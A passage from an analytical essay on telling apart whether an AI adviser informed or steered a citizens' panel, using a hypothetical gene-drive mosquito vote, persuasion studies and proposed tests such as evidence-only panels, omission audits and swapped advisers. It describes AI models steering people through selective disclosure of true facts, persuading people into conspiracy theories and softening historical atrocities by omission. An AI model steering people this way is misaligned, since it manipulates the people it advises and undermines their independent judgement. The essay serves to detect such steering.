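If an adviser supplies arguments that a panel was missing, members should still be able to use them after the government switches the adviser off. If approval in the assisted mosquito panel fell from 12 back to 8 within a month, people who trust the adviser would need to explain why. However, the evidence doesn't support the simple rule that lasting approval is a sign of better information and fading approval is a sign of steering.

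### Three things that can last

Durability is how much of a change made during deliberation remains afterwards. For an assisted body, that means after members lose access to the adviser. A member's conclusion is durable if she would still vote the same way. Her ability to give reasons for it without help and to defend it against new objections may also last.

She can keep one of these and lose the others. She might still approve of release but remember only that the evidence was reassuring. Or she might list three good reasons but not know how to answer when someone points out that every study took place on a small island.

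The table shows what we would expect to happen to each after different kinds of change.

| Source of the result | Conclusion | Reasons | Defence against new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Should last unless members forget the facts or learn new ones | Main reasons should outlast the details | Should survive weak objections and give way to strong ones |
| Steering | Can last if nobody contradicts it | Few if members just deferred, plentiful but one-sided if the adviser selected true facts | Likely to weaken when members hear what the adviser left out |
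| Noise from the draw | Should last, because members arrived with it | The ones they arrived with | About as good as before |
| Noise from the talk | Likely to fade once members leave the room | Often thin | Likely to be weak |

A difference between the panels can last even if it arose by chance when members were selected, so a lasting conclusion isn't necessarily sound. If the assisted panel happened to include four extra supporters of release, they will probably still support it next year, though the adviser did not influence them.

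People can also forget good reasons. Someone who spends a week comparing cars often can't repeat the comparison a year later, but the choice may still have been sensible. In the California ballot trial, the chatbot users' advantage in knowledge had disappeared a week later.

### How long conclusions last without AI

A fair test would not require the assisted panel's views to last longer than views usually do after deliberation. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, provide the most useful comparison. They followed the participants in America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters discussed five policy areas, while a control group of 844 only answered surveys.

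The researchers took the 26 proposals that most sharply divided Republicans from Democrats and averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores.

| Area | Before | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
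| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, where opinion moved most, less than a third of the change remained. When the researchers compared participants with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear, even on health care, which had looked like an exception.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the poll, because it is meant to capture what people think while the issues are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. This seems right, since a juror forgetting the evidence a year after a trial doesn't show that the verdict was wrong. But the same defence applies to the assisted panel, so the government can't dismiss its 60% for fading if the unassisted panel's 40% would have faded too.

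Some effects on people's habits lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They also got better at identifying which party controlled each house of Congress. This improvement appeared only in the ten-month survey, not straight after the weekend, which suggests they had kept learning on their own.

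The results on voting are more striking but harder to interpret. A year after the event, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group. However, participants were more educated from the start and about 0.3 points more liberal on the 10-point scale. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because a model based on the control group still underestimated Biden's support among participants with middling scores. But the researchers traced only about 2 percentage points of the intended vote for Biden to the weekend's changes in policy views.

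### How long the effects of AI conversations last

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can change minds durably. The researchers asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes arguing against the theory and responding to each person's evidence. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who chatted about a neutral topic. The reduction had not changed significantly ten days or two months later. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

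We would expect this if good evidence produced lasting changes. But later work found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

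The researchers then told the people in the first group that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started, so people readily gave up a belief that an AI had just persuaded them to adopt. The experiment doesn't show that sound beliefs are harder to reverse, because nobody later argued for the theory to the people who had come to doubt it. The correction also revealed a deception, which an ordinary objection wouldn't do. Because the researchers corrected the false claims immediately, we can't tell how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

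*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found less certain effects at follow-up. It tested conversations with a language model in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about these events, but one to two months later, only some analyses found an effect on other conspiracy beliefs.

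Changes in policy views seem to fade faster. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models argued for assigned positions, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their 2026 experiments in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

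The researchers had reason to expect the AI's influence to fade faster than the humans', because its long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, and attitudes that people examine less carefully tend to fade sooner. But the share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for the AI as for the human persuaders. This counts against the idea that AI influence is especially shallow, at least in short text conversations.

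It isn't clear why the conspiracy beliefs stayed weaker while the policy views moved back toward where they started. The length of the follow-up can't fully explain it, since more than half of the effect on policy views had disappeared after one month. Perhaps a single fact can settle whether a conspiracy theory is plausible, whereas people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate in the news. If so, the assisted mosquito panel's beliefs about other species might last longer than its approval of release.

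### Moral judgments

Few experiments have checked people's moral views weeks after they used AI. Studies usually measure attitudes right after a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with a model over four weeks, was created partly to address this.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured moral judgments again after a delay. They first asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated the scenario above 5 and for strictness if the rating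 was below 5.

About two weeks later, 47 people rated the scenarios again. The ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Those it had tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other scenarios barely changed. The chatbot chose its side based on the person's starting position, not the merits, so this is some evidence that successful steering can last.

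The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out, but a larger study in which the chatbot also pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing. Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they found both chatbots equally convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it convincing.

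*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military cadets, also reports lasting change, but it didn't test whether the change lasted. For three months, 62 cadets trained with a robot or human adviser. They then faced a wartime dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. They answered once without advice, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after a recommendation to minimise civilian deaths. They gave all three answers in one task, and the three months of training came before any of this advice.

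After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and 28 of those changed again after the second. In the end, 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer and 14 finished with a different one, which the paper counts as a lasting change. But hardly any of the 14 can have kept the answer they gave after the first recommendation. Across all 62 cadets, 19 finished more protective of civilians than they started and only one finished less protective. Most of the "lasting" change was therefore towards protecting civilians, the direction of the advice they had just heard.

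The cadets' reasons changed as well. The share of explanations that appealed to minimising total deaths fell from 49% to 22%, while appeals to protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. Very few cadets wrote that they were simply following the adviser. The cadets may have sincerely found reasons to fit the latest recommendation, or the second recommendation may have reminded them of what they already believed. In either case, the reasons people give immediately after advice are weak evidence of what they will still think without it.

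### What persistence can show

Whether a change of mind lasts helps to distinguish information from steering only if changes caused by one last more often than changes caused by the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of informed changes last a month and 40% of steered ones do. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that a change had lasted, should now put the probability of information at 60%. That is a small increase, and the real difference could be smaller. The steered moral ratings in Hong Kong lasted two weeks, while most of the changes after a carefully balanced Deliberative Poll had disappeared within ten months.

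Testing whether people remember their reasons and whether their conclusions withstand new objections should distinguish them better. In the earlier example of six equally good studies, the panelist whose adviser left out two worrying ones was 80% confident that release is safe. If someone now tells her about those two, her confidence drops to 50%. A panelist who had heard about all six was already at 50% and stays there, because she already knew about both studies.

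Asking for reasons wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the steered panelist could have described four real studies accurately. Asking would have been more useful if she had just deferred to a recommendation and had little else to say, so the government needs both tests.

### A withdrawal protocol

The government could test both mosquito panels as follows:

1. Withdraw the adviser after the final vote, and ask members of both panels not to consult any AI about gene drives.
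2. Wait about a month.
3. Ask each member to write down, privately and without notes, how she would vote now, why, and what the best argument on the other side is.
4. Have her hear and question people who sincerely hold the opposite view and can present the best case for it.
5. Hold another private vote.

A month is a compromise between a day, after which members may just repeat the adviser's phrases, and a year, after which both panels may have forgotten nearly everything. The government can't stop people from asking a chatbot at home, so it should at least ask who did. It should also record who doesn't come back and, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did, check whether the result would still hold if those people had all reverted to their original views.

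People who don't know which panel a member belonged to should assess the written answers. They could also ask her about a changed case, such as whether she would still approve if a new vaccine halved deaths from malaria. This would help show whether she understands her reasons, because a member who has only memorised them may be unable to work out whether they still apply.

The step with the opposing case needs the most care. The cadets show that people may follow whatever they heard last, so a change of vote doesn't prove that the original view was badly founded. Refusing to change isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a stubborn member would never change their vote. One solution is to give some members a strong objection and others one that sounds similar but contains a serious flaw. Well-informed members should shift more in response to the strong one. If both groups shift equally,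 they may just be deferring again.

The comparison between panels should also match people who changed their minds with the adviser to people who changed their minds without it. Suppose that 8 of the 12 assisted members who approved of release abandon it after hearing the opposing case, compared with 2 of the 8 unassisted members who approved. The gap may arise because the 12 include four people who changed their minds only a month ago, while the 8 supported release all along. The numbers are also too small to show that the adviser made a difference. If it made none, a gap at least this large would still occur about 17% of the time, even if members decided independently.

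If most assisted members still approve, can explain why, and respond sensibly to objections, it becomes more likely that better information explains the difference. If they still approve but can't say why, the result is ambiguous, because they may have forgotten good reasons or never had any. If approval collapses when members hear about evidence that the adviser had but didn't mention, it becomes more likely that the adviser steered them. The government should consider the result alongside other evidence, such as how a different adviser would have affected the vote.

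### Does relying on an adviser weaken moral skill?

Using an AI adviser may also leave members worse at moral reasoning than if they had never used one, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. People get better at noticing what matters in a situation through practice, and they get less practice if a machine does the noticing for them.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, worry that someone who follows an adviser's recommendations may do the right thing without understanding why. If the adviser then becomes unavailable, which they call decoupling, she goes back to judging as she did before. They draw on Alison Hills's argument that a person can get knowledge by deferring to someone else but has to form understanding for herself. Someone who knows that one theft was wrong may not recognise the next case unless she also understands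 why it was wrong.

A panelist who returns to where she started has failed to improve, though, rather than lost skill. The evidence of actual loss that Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite is about navigation, where relying on GPS can weaken people's sense of direction. Moral skills may weaken in the same way, but a few days with an adviser seem unlikely to weaken a mosquito panelist's by much. The worry is more serious for people who ask an AI about every difficult choice for years, and for a long reflection in which humanity leaves most of the thinking to AI advisers.

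They reply that the harm depends on how the adviser works. A friend can tell you that it is raining, or point to the window so that you see it yourself. They think a moral adviser should help you see for yourself, mainly by asking Socratic questions. They mention research in which professional Go players improved after watching AI systems play, so exposure to a better reasoner need not make people passive.

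The benefits of a reflective conversation with an AI may also outlast it. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that such dialogues increased participants' intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong, and that the increase was the same size two weeks later. This doesn't show that participants reasoned better about any particular question, but we would expect the opposite result if talking to an AI simply encouraged people to stop thinking.

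Answering an adviser's questions is tiring, and a panelist may prefer an adviser that just tells her what to do. Questions can also bias the panel. An adviser that asks only about dying children will lead panelists to find reasons on one side, and they would then remember those reasons well because they had worked them out themselves.

To check for deskilling, the government could give both panels a new question, such as whether to release gene-drive mice to protect seabirds on an island, and let neither use an adviser. If, across many randomly assigned panels, members who previously had the adviser overlook considerations that the other members notice, the adviser has probably made them more dependent. If they notice more, they have learned something they can use without it.

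## Tests that tell information, steering and noise apart

How long an opinion lasts is only weak evidence of what caused it. Researchers can also compare an adviser's influence with that of human deliberation, or change one feature of the panels at a time and measure how the gap changes. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, is the only large attempt so far to use human deliberation as the standard.

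### Judging AI by human deliberation

DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. The 4,088 participants gave their views before and after chatting with one of six models, without knowing which one. The researchers then compared the average shift in opinion on each proposal with the shift in the original poll.

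The two sets of shifts correlated significantly, and the six models influenced people in similar ways. However, the polls had brought people's opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 on a 10-point scale, whereas it rose by about 0.1 after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. But the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group, which chatted about travel, so discussing the proposals may not have caused it.

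The correlation is reassuring, but it would miss some biases. It shows only that the proposals that gained the most support in the polls also tended to gain the most after the chats. If a model had added half a point to everyone's support for every proposal, the correlation would have been the same. A good result across 65 proposals also doesn't show that a model is unbiased about gene drives.

To use Deliberative Polls as a standard, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, ask readers to make the normative assumption that opinions in the polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. Readers also have to assume that another random sample would have changed its mind in a similar way. The Texas energy polls support the second assumption for the direction of change, but less so for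 its size. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by using faulty arguments or telling them only one side.

Because a model might also do better than a poll, Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually. They would be especially concerned about differences that benefit the company that makes the model.

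This caveat matters a lot in the mosquito case because human deliberation is one side of the disagreement. If we take the unassisted panel's 40% as the standard, the assisted panel is wrong by definition. That is as circular as taking the assisted panel's 60% as the standard because we trust the adviser. DeliberationBench can't show which of two panels is right, but it can still identify models that deserve a closer look because they regularly move people against the results of well-run polls.

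### What each explanation predicts

The government can instead run tests that don't assume either panel is right. The table shows what three of the explanations predict in the invented case.

| Test | Better information | Steering | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat both kinds of panel many times | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap shrinks toward zero |
| Give the adviser's facts and arguments to new panels that have no adviser | Approval rises toward 60% | Approval stays near 40% if members deferred to the adviser, but rises if its facts were one-sided | No consistent difference from the unassisted panels |
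| Use an adviser that leans the other way | Approval stays near 60% | Approval falls, perhaps below 40% | No consistent change |
| Audit what the adviser left out | Omissions are minor or affect both sides equally | Omissions mostly help the case for release | Any omissions made little difference to the votes |
| Check whether members moved in parallel or changed places | Either | Either | Either |

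The other two explanations are harder to test because they can produce the same results as these three. Suppose the unassisted panels went wrong through group polarization. New panels given the adviser's facts might polarize in the same way and stay near 40%, which is also the result we would expect if the assisted members had merely deferred to the adviser. Or suppose both kinds of panel reflected soundly, but the adviser tended to raise children's deaths first. An adviser that raised the permanence of the change first might then reverse the result, just as it would if the first adviser had steered its panels.

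### Repeating the panels

Repetition is the only one of these tests designed mainly to detect noise. Because members of a panel influence one another, detecting a 20-point gap would take at least seven panels on each side under the earlier assumptions. Running that many citizens' juries would be expensive, but short online discussions are much cheaper. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment with 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, members of 128 groups reflected on it with an AI, members of 132 did a reflection exercise without AI, and members of 131 watched an irrelevant video.

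The exercise without AI is worth copying because using an adviser also gives panelists more time to think about the question. Some of the mosquito panel's shift might have happened if members had spent that time writing in a notebook instead. If panels that reflect without AI shift just as much, the adviser's facts and leaning are both poor explanations for the shift.

But all members of a small group may be on the same side, as they were in 52.8% of the groups that discussed federal funding for public broadcasting. The government should therefore check that a result from groups of three also holds in at least a few full panels.

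Each assisted panel should also start its own conversation with the adviser. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and separate conversations help average out this random variation.

### The evidence-only panel

An evidence-only panel is a fresh panel that receives the facts and arguments the assisted body relied on, but no adviser. The government could set one up as follows:

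1. Collect every factual claim and argument that the adviser gave the assisted panel.
2. Remove its recommendations, compliments and repetition.
3. Ask supporters and opponents of release to check that the wording is fair.
4. Give the resulting pack to people newly drawn by lot, who deliberate for the same number of days as the other panels.

The test assumes that good evidence can persuade people without the AI that supplied it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides some support for this. AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and the paper reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed features of these conversations to see which ones mattered. In the first, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was about the same (11.6 points) when the researchers told the model to inform people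 instead of persuading them, but only 3.8 points when they told it to persuade without facts or reasoning. In the second, a single message tailored to the person kept about 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%).

Other experiments suggest that removing the conversation weakens persuasion more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* compared conversations about the attacks on Trump and Kirk with a fixed list of known facts. The conversations reduced belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant chat, while the list reduced it by about 1.

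The list may have done badly because everyone received the same facts, whatever their reasons for believing the theory. If so, an evidence-only panel could stay near 40% because members didn't find answers to their particular questions in its pack, even if the adviser never steered anyone. A human librarian could reduce this problem by finding the relevant parts of the pack when members ask.

The panel also has to deliberate as well as read. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compared 100 people who attended a weekend citizens' assembly in Ireland with 101 who had been willing to come but couldn't. Both groups received the same written material about closing the government's budget deficit. Among those who attended, support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85%, and opposition to selling state assets rose from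 49% to 91%. Among those who only read the material, opinion hardly changed on either question.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of talking. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, some people may not have read the material, and those who attended also heard experts in person. Readers may also have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the totals the same. When O'Malley and colleagues counted movement in either direction, those who attended changed significantly more on only two of eight questions.

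Randomized designs avoid the first of these problems. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to deliberate about immigration online with others, deliberate alone, or only receive information. Deliberating with others brought more benefits on several measures. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, used a Deliberative Poll in the New Haven area on airport expansion and revenue-sharing between towns. They had half the participants discuss revenue-sharing first. With this design, researchers can survey participants halfway through and compare those who have discussed an issue with those who have only prepared for it. The government could use it to check how much of an evidence-only panel's shift comes from the pack and how much comes from discussion.

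### Why selective disclosure can pass

Even a perfectly run evidence-only panel can't detect every kind of steering. In the earlier example of the six studies, the adviser left out two of the worrying ones, and a panelist who weighed the other four correctly became 80% confident that release was safe. If the evidence pack contains only those four studies, a careful reader of the pack will also reach 80%, so comparing the two results won't reveal the omission.

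So if approval rises in the evidence-only panel, the government learns that the content can persuade people without the adviser. It still has to look for what the adviser left out to learn whether the content was a fair sample of what the adviser could have said.

### Auditing omissions

Checking the adviser's statements for accuracy won't be enough to tell information from steering. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports grades for language models' answers about historical events. Among the answers that departed from the facts, 71.5% to 86.3% did so by omitting or softening the worst parts, or by giving false balance. For example, an answer might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict", and a reader who checked would find that people had in fact been displaced during a conflict.

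An AI auditor may not notice omissions either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each pair of notes was identical except for one error, and the study measured how often a model gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight ways of setting up the task, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

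Fox and colleagues argue that the model misses omissions because they leave no text for it to examine. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of the two methods that did this still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

The mosquito audit should therefore start by having experts, chosen by both supporters and opponents of release, list the important studies and arguments before they read any of the adviser's conversations. They would then check whether the adviser mentioned each one. In an invented example, the experts list 15 points on each side, and the adviser mentioned 13 for release and 6 against. If those 19 points had been picked at random from the 30, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

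That still wouldn't prove steering. The nine missing points against release might be the weakest on the list, or members might have asked only about malaria deaths. The auditors should look separately at the adviser's answers to open questions, such as what the main risks are, because these show which points it raises without being asked about them. They should also audit the unassisted panel's briefing papers and witnesses in the same way.

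The government can then test whether the omissions mattered by giving a second set of evidence-only panels a completed pack that adds everything important the adviser left out. If approval is much lower with the completed pack than with the original, the adviser's selection influenced the vote. For questions of value, the completed pack may still omit something important if the experts left it off their list.

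### Swapping the adviser

The government can also test for steering by giving new panels an adviser with the same evidence but the opposite leaning. It can't just buy a system from another company, because different companies' models may lean the same way. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to write or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still tended to shift the posts in similar directions, such as toward gun control and against atheism. This fits DeliberationBench's finding that six models had similar effects on people.

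Changing the model's instructions is a better approach. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added an ideological viewpoint to the instructions, the shifts changed predictably. For example, a shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. They also studied a feature on X in which the model Grok explains posts. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, which the researchers traced to one guideline in its instructions. The government should therefore read its adviser's instructions closely, as well as use them to create the opposite adviser.

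Asking an adviser for its opinion is a less reliable way to find out which way it leans. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they shifted people's posts. On atheism, they expressed favourable opinions but tended to make posts less favourable.

Panelists shouldn't know which adviser they have. In an experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of economic misconceptions when researchers had warned them that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. If panelists knew that the new adviser opposed release, they might discount what it told them, so an unchanged result would show little. But a government shouldn't secretly give a biased adviser to a panel whose vote counts. It could use separate test panels, tell all of them that some advisers have a leaning,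 and reveal which ones afterwards.

If approval falls with the new adviser, an adviser's leaning can move panels. This doesn't show that the original adviser had a leaning, because the new one may have done all the steering. It would help to test one adviser that argues for release and another that argues against it. Suppose panels average 13 approvals with the adviser for release and 6 with the adviser against. The original adviser's 12 would then look much like the result of arguing for release. If panels also averaged 11 or 12 approvals with the adviser against release, the leaning would seem to make little difference, and the evidence would be a better explanation.

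Even in the first case, the original adviser may have resembled an advocate for release because the evidence strongly favours release. The omission audit would help show whether that was the reason.

### Parallel movement and reshuffling

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose checking whether people change places relative to one another. Suppose four panelists rate their support for release from 0 to 10. The table gives two invented outcomes with the same final ratings.

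| Panelist | Before | After, moving in parallel | After, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Emil | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Farah | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gus | 8 | 10 | 6 |

The average rises from 5 to 7 in both cases. In the parallel case everyone moves up by 2, while in the reshuffled case Dina overtakes two people and Gus falls behind two. Goyal and colleagues measure this with Kendall's rank correlation:

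*τ* = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse) / all pairs

With parallel movement, all six pairs keep their order, so *τ* is 1. In the reshuffled case, three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so *τ* is 0. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". They suggest that parallel movement may reflect conformity, while mixing may mean that people reconsidered their views after hearing the arguments.

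They applied the measure to two online Deliberative Polls held with Meta, and compared participants with a control group that only answered the surveys. In the first poll, which covered 32 countries, the median *τ* was 0.248 for 6,342 participants and 0.296 for the control group, and *τ* was lower among participants on 69 of 71 questions. In the second poll, the median was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, and *τ* was lower among participants on 41 of 44 questions.

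The effect is consistent but small. In the first poll, about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% in the control group. Many people who never deliberated changed places too, perhaps because they answered carelessly or had no firm opinion. Without a control group, the researchers could have wrongly attributed all the reordering to deliberation.

For the mosquito panels, the measure can describe how opinions changed but can't separate information from steering. If everyone learns that release is safer than they thought, they may all move up together for a good reason. If an adviser steers only the people who trust it, those people will overtake the others and *τ* will fall. Random changes also lower *τ*. *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* describes a statistical method that addresses this by separating persuasion in small groups from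 measurement error, but biased and fair advisers can both persuade people.

Panels of 20 are also too small for the measure. The government would need more than a thousand people on each side to detect a difference in *τ* of 0.05 on a single question, even if people's answers were independent.

It would be more useful to predict which members would change their votes. The government could check whether the members who corrected a factual mistake were the ones who changed their votes. It could also check whether the shift was largest among members who trusted AI from the start, as it should be if deference caused it. This second test isn't decisive either, because people who trust an adviser may also pay more attention to its evidence. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, the AI had a larger effect on the beliefs of people who trusted AI more, but the effect was still 10.7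 points among people whose trust was well below average.

Transcripts might help, but only if researchers can recognise a good argument. In a third event, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved toward the side their members' statements favoured, and that the link was stronger when the statements included examples or anecdotes. Introducing something new made no detectable difference. This could mean people respond to reasons more than to new facts. But an adviser that steers people can also supply anecdotes, so finding the same pattern in the assisted panel would not rule out steering.

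### Combining the results

No single test settles whether a difference comes from information, steering or noise, but Bayes' rule can combine the results of several. It multiplies the probability of each explanation by how likely the result would be if that explanation were true, then divides each product by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the government starts with a 0.50 probability that better information explains the gap, and 0.25 each for steering and noise. It then runs two tests. In one, approval rises in the evidence-only panels. In the other, an adviser with the opposite leaning reverses the original result. The numbers in the table are invented.

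| | Better information | Steering | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that evidence-only panels would shift | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after they shift | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Chance that an opposite adviser would reverse the result | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability after it does | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

For the first test, the products are 0.35, 0.075 and 0.025, which add up to 0.45. Dividing 0.35 by 0.45 gives a probability of 0.78 for better information. The second test moves the probabilities the other way and makes steering the most likely explanation. If the opposite adviser had not reversed the result, the probability of better information would have risen to 0.88.

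Selective disclosure can explain both results, even though they may seem to contradict each other. If the first adviser picked true facts that favoured release, those facts could persuade a new panel even without the adviser. An adviser with the opposite leaning would pick other true facts and persuade its panels to vote the other way.

The 0.3 for steering in the first test is therefore an important assumption. It is reasonable if an adviser that steers usually does so through recommendations or repetition, which the evidence pack leaves out. If it usually steers by selecting facts, the figure might be 0.7, the same as for information. The evidence-only test would then leave information twice as likely as steering, as it was at the start, and the reversal would raise the probability of steering to 0.75.

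The 0.1 for noise assumes that the government runs several evidence-only panels. With only one panel of 20, there would be about a 25% chance of at least 12 approvals even if every panelist were equally likely to vote either way. The government should also decide before the test what counts as a shift. Otherwise, people who trust the adviser may count 10 approvals as a shift, while people who don't may insist on 12.

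Multiplying the likelihoods this way also assumes that, under each explanation, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of the other's result. This could easily be false. If the government compares both sets of new panels with the same unassisted panel, and that panel was unusually opposed to release, both comparisons will be wrong in the same direction.

### When several causes operate

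Bayes' rule, as used here, treats the three explanations as mutually exclusive, but the gap may have several causes. A 0.57 probability of steering doesn't mean that steering produced 57% of the gap. If information and steering both contributed, the more probable explanation may also change from test to test, because each test detects a different cause.

With enough panels, the government can estimate the size of each contribution instead. Suppose it runs many panels of each kind and finds these invented averages:

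| Panels | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | 40% |
| Evidence-only, with the completed pack | 48% |
| Evidence-only, with the adviser's original pack | 54% |
| Assisted | 60% |

The first 8 points are the part most plausibly explained by better information, because the evidence and arguments behind them still persuade people who also hear what the adviser left out. The next 6 points disappear when the government adds the missing material, so they come from the adviser's selection of evidence and arguments. The last 6 points depend on having the adviser present. Members may have deferred to it, but it may also have explained the evidence better than a written pack could. Panels with opposite advisers could help to distinguish deference from better explanation, especially if both advisers had to present everything in the completed pack.

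In practice, these parts may not simply add up. For example, the missing studies might matter more to people who can ask an adviser about them, so no single number would describe the effect of the selection.

Measuring the parts is also much harder than detecting the whole gap. With the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, a 6-point difference would reach two standard errors only with about 1,600 people in each condition, in 80 panels of 20. A government could hardly run that many citizens' juries lasting several days. It could run short online groups instead, if it were willing to assume that an adviser influences people in much the same way in an hour as over several days.

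## What the disagreement gives each body reason to believe

The government's tests could take months. Until they finish, members of each mosquito panel may know little more than that the other panel voted differently. Philosophers who study "peer disagreement" ask whether that alone should make the members less confident. An epistemic peer is someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it.

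### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill equally, with a 20% tip. One diner works out in her head that each person owes $43, but her friend gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

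Before they did the sum, she would have said that if they disagreed, she and her friend were equally likely to be wrong. She already knew then that she would find her own working convincing, so finding it convincing now is no reason to think the mistake is more likely to be her friend's.

This is a conciliatory view, on which people should often move toward the opinions of those who disagree with them. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends a version called the equal weight view. Suppose two people think they are equally good at judging horse races, but one of them is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would estimate that she had been right in about 70. She would then conclude that she was the better judge without having checked a single result, which Elga thinks is absurd.

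Both arguments rely on a principle that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. Under this principle, someone deciding how far to trust another person's belief about a claim should not rely on the reasoning behind her own belief about it. Otherwise a layperson could dismiss every expert in a field by arguing that they had all reached the wrong answer.

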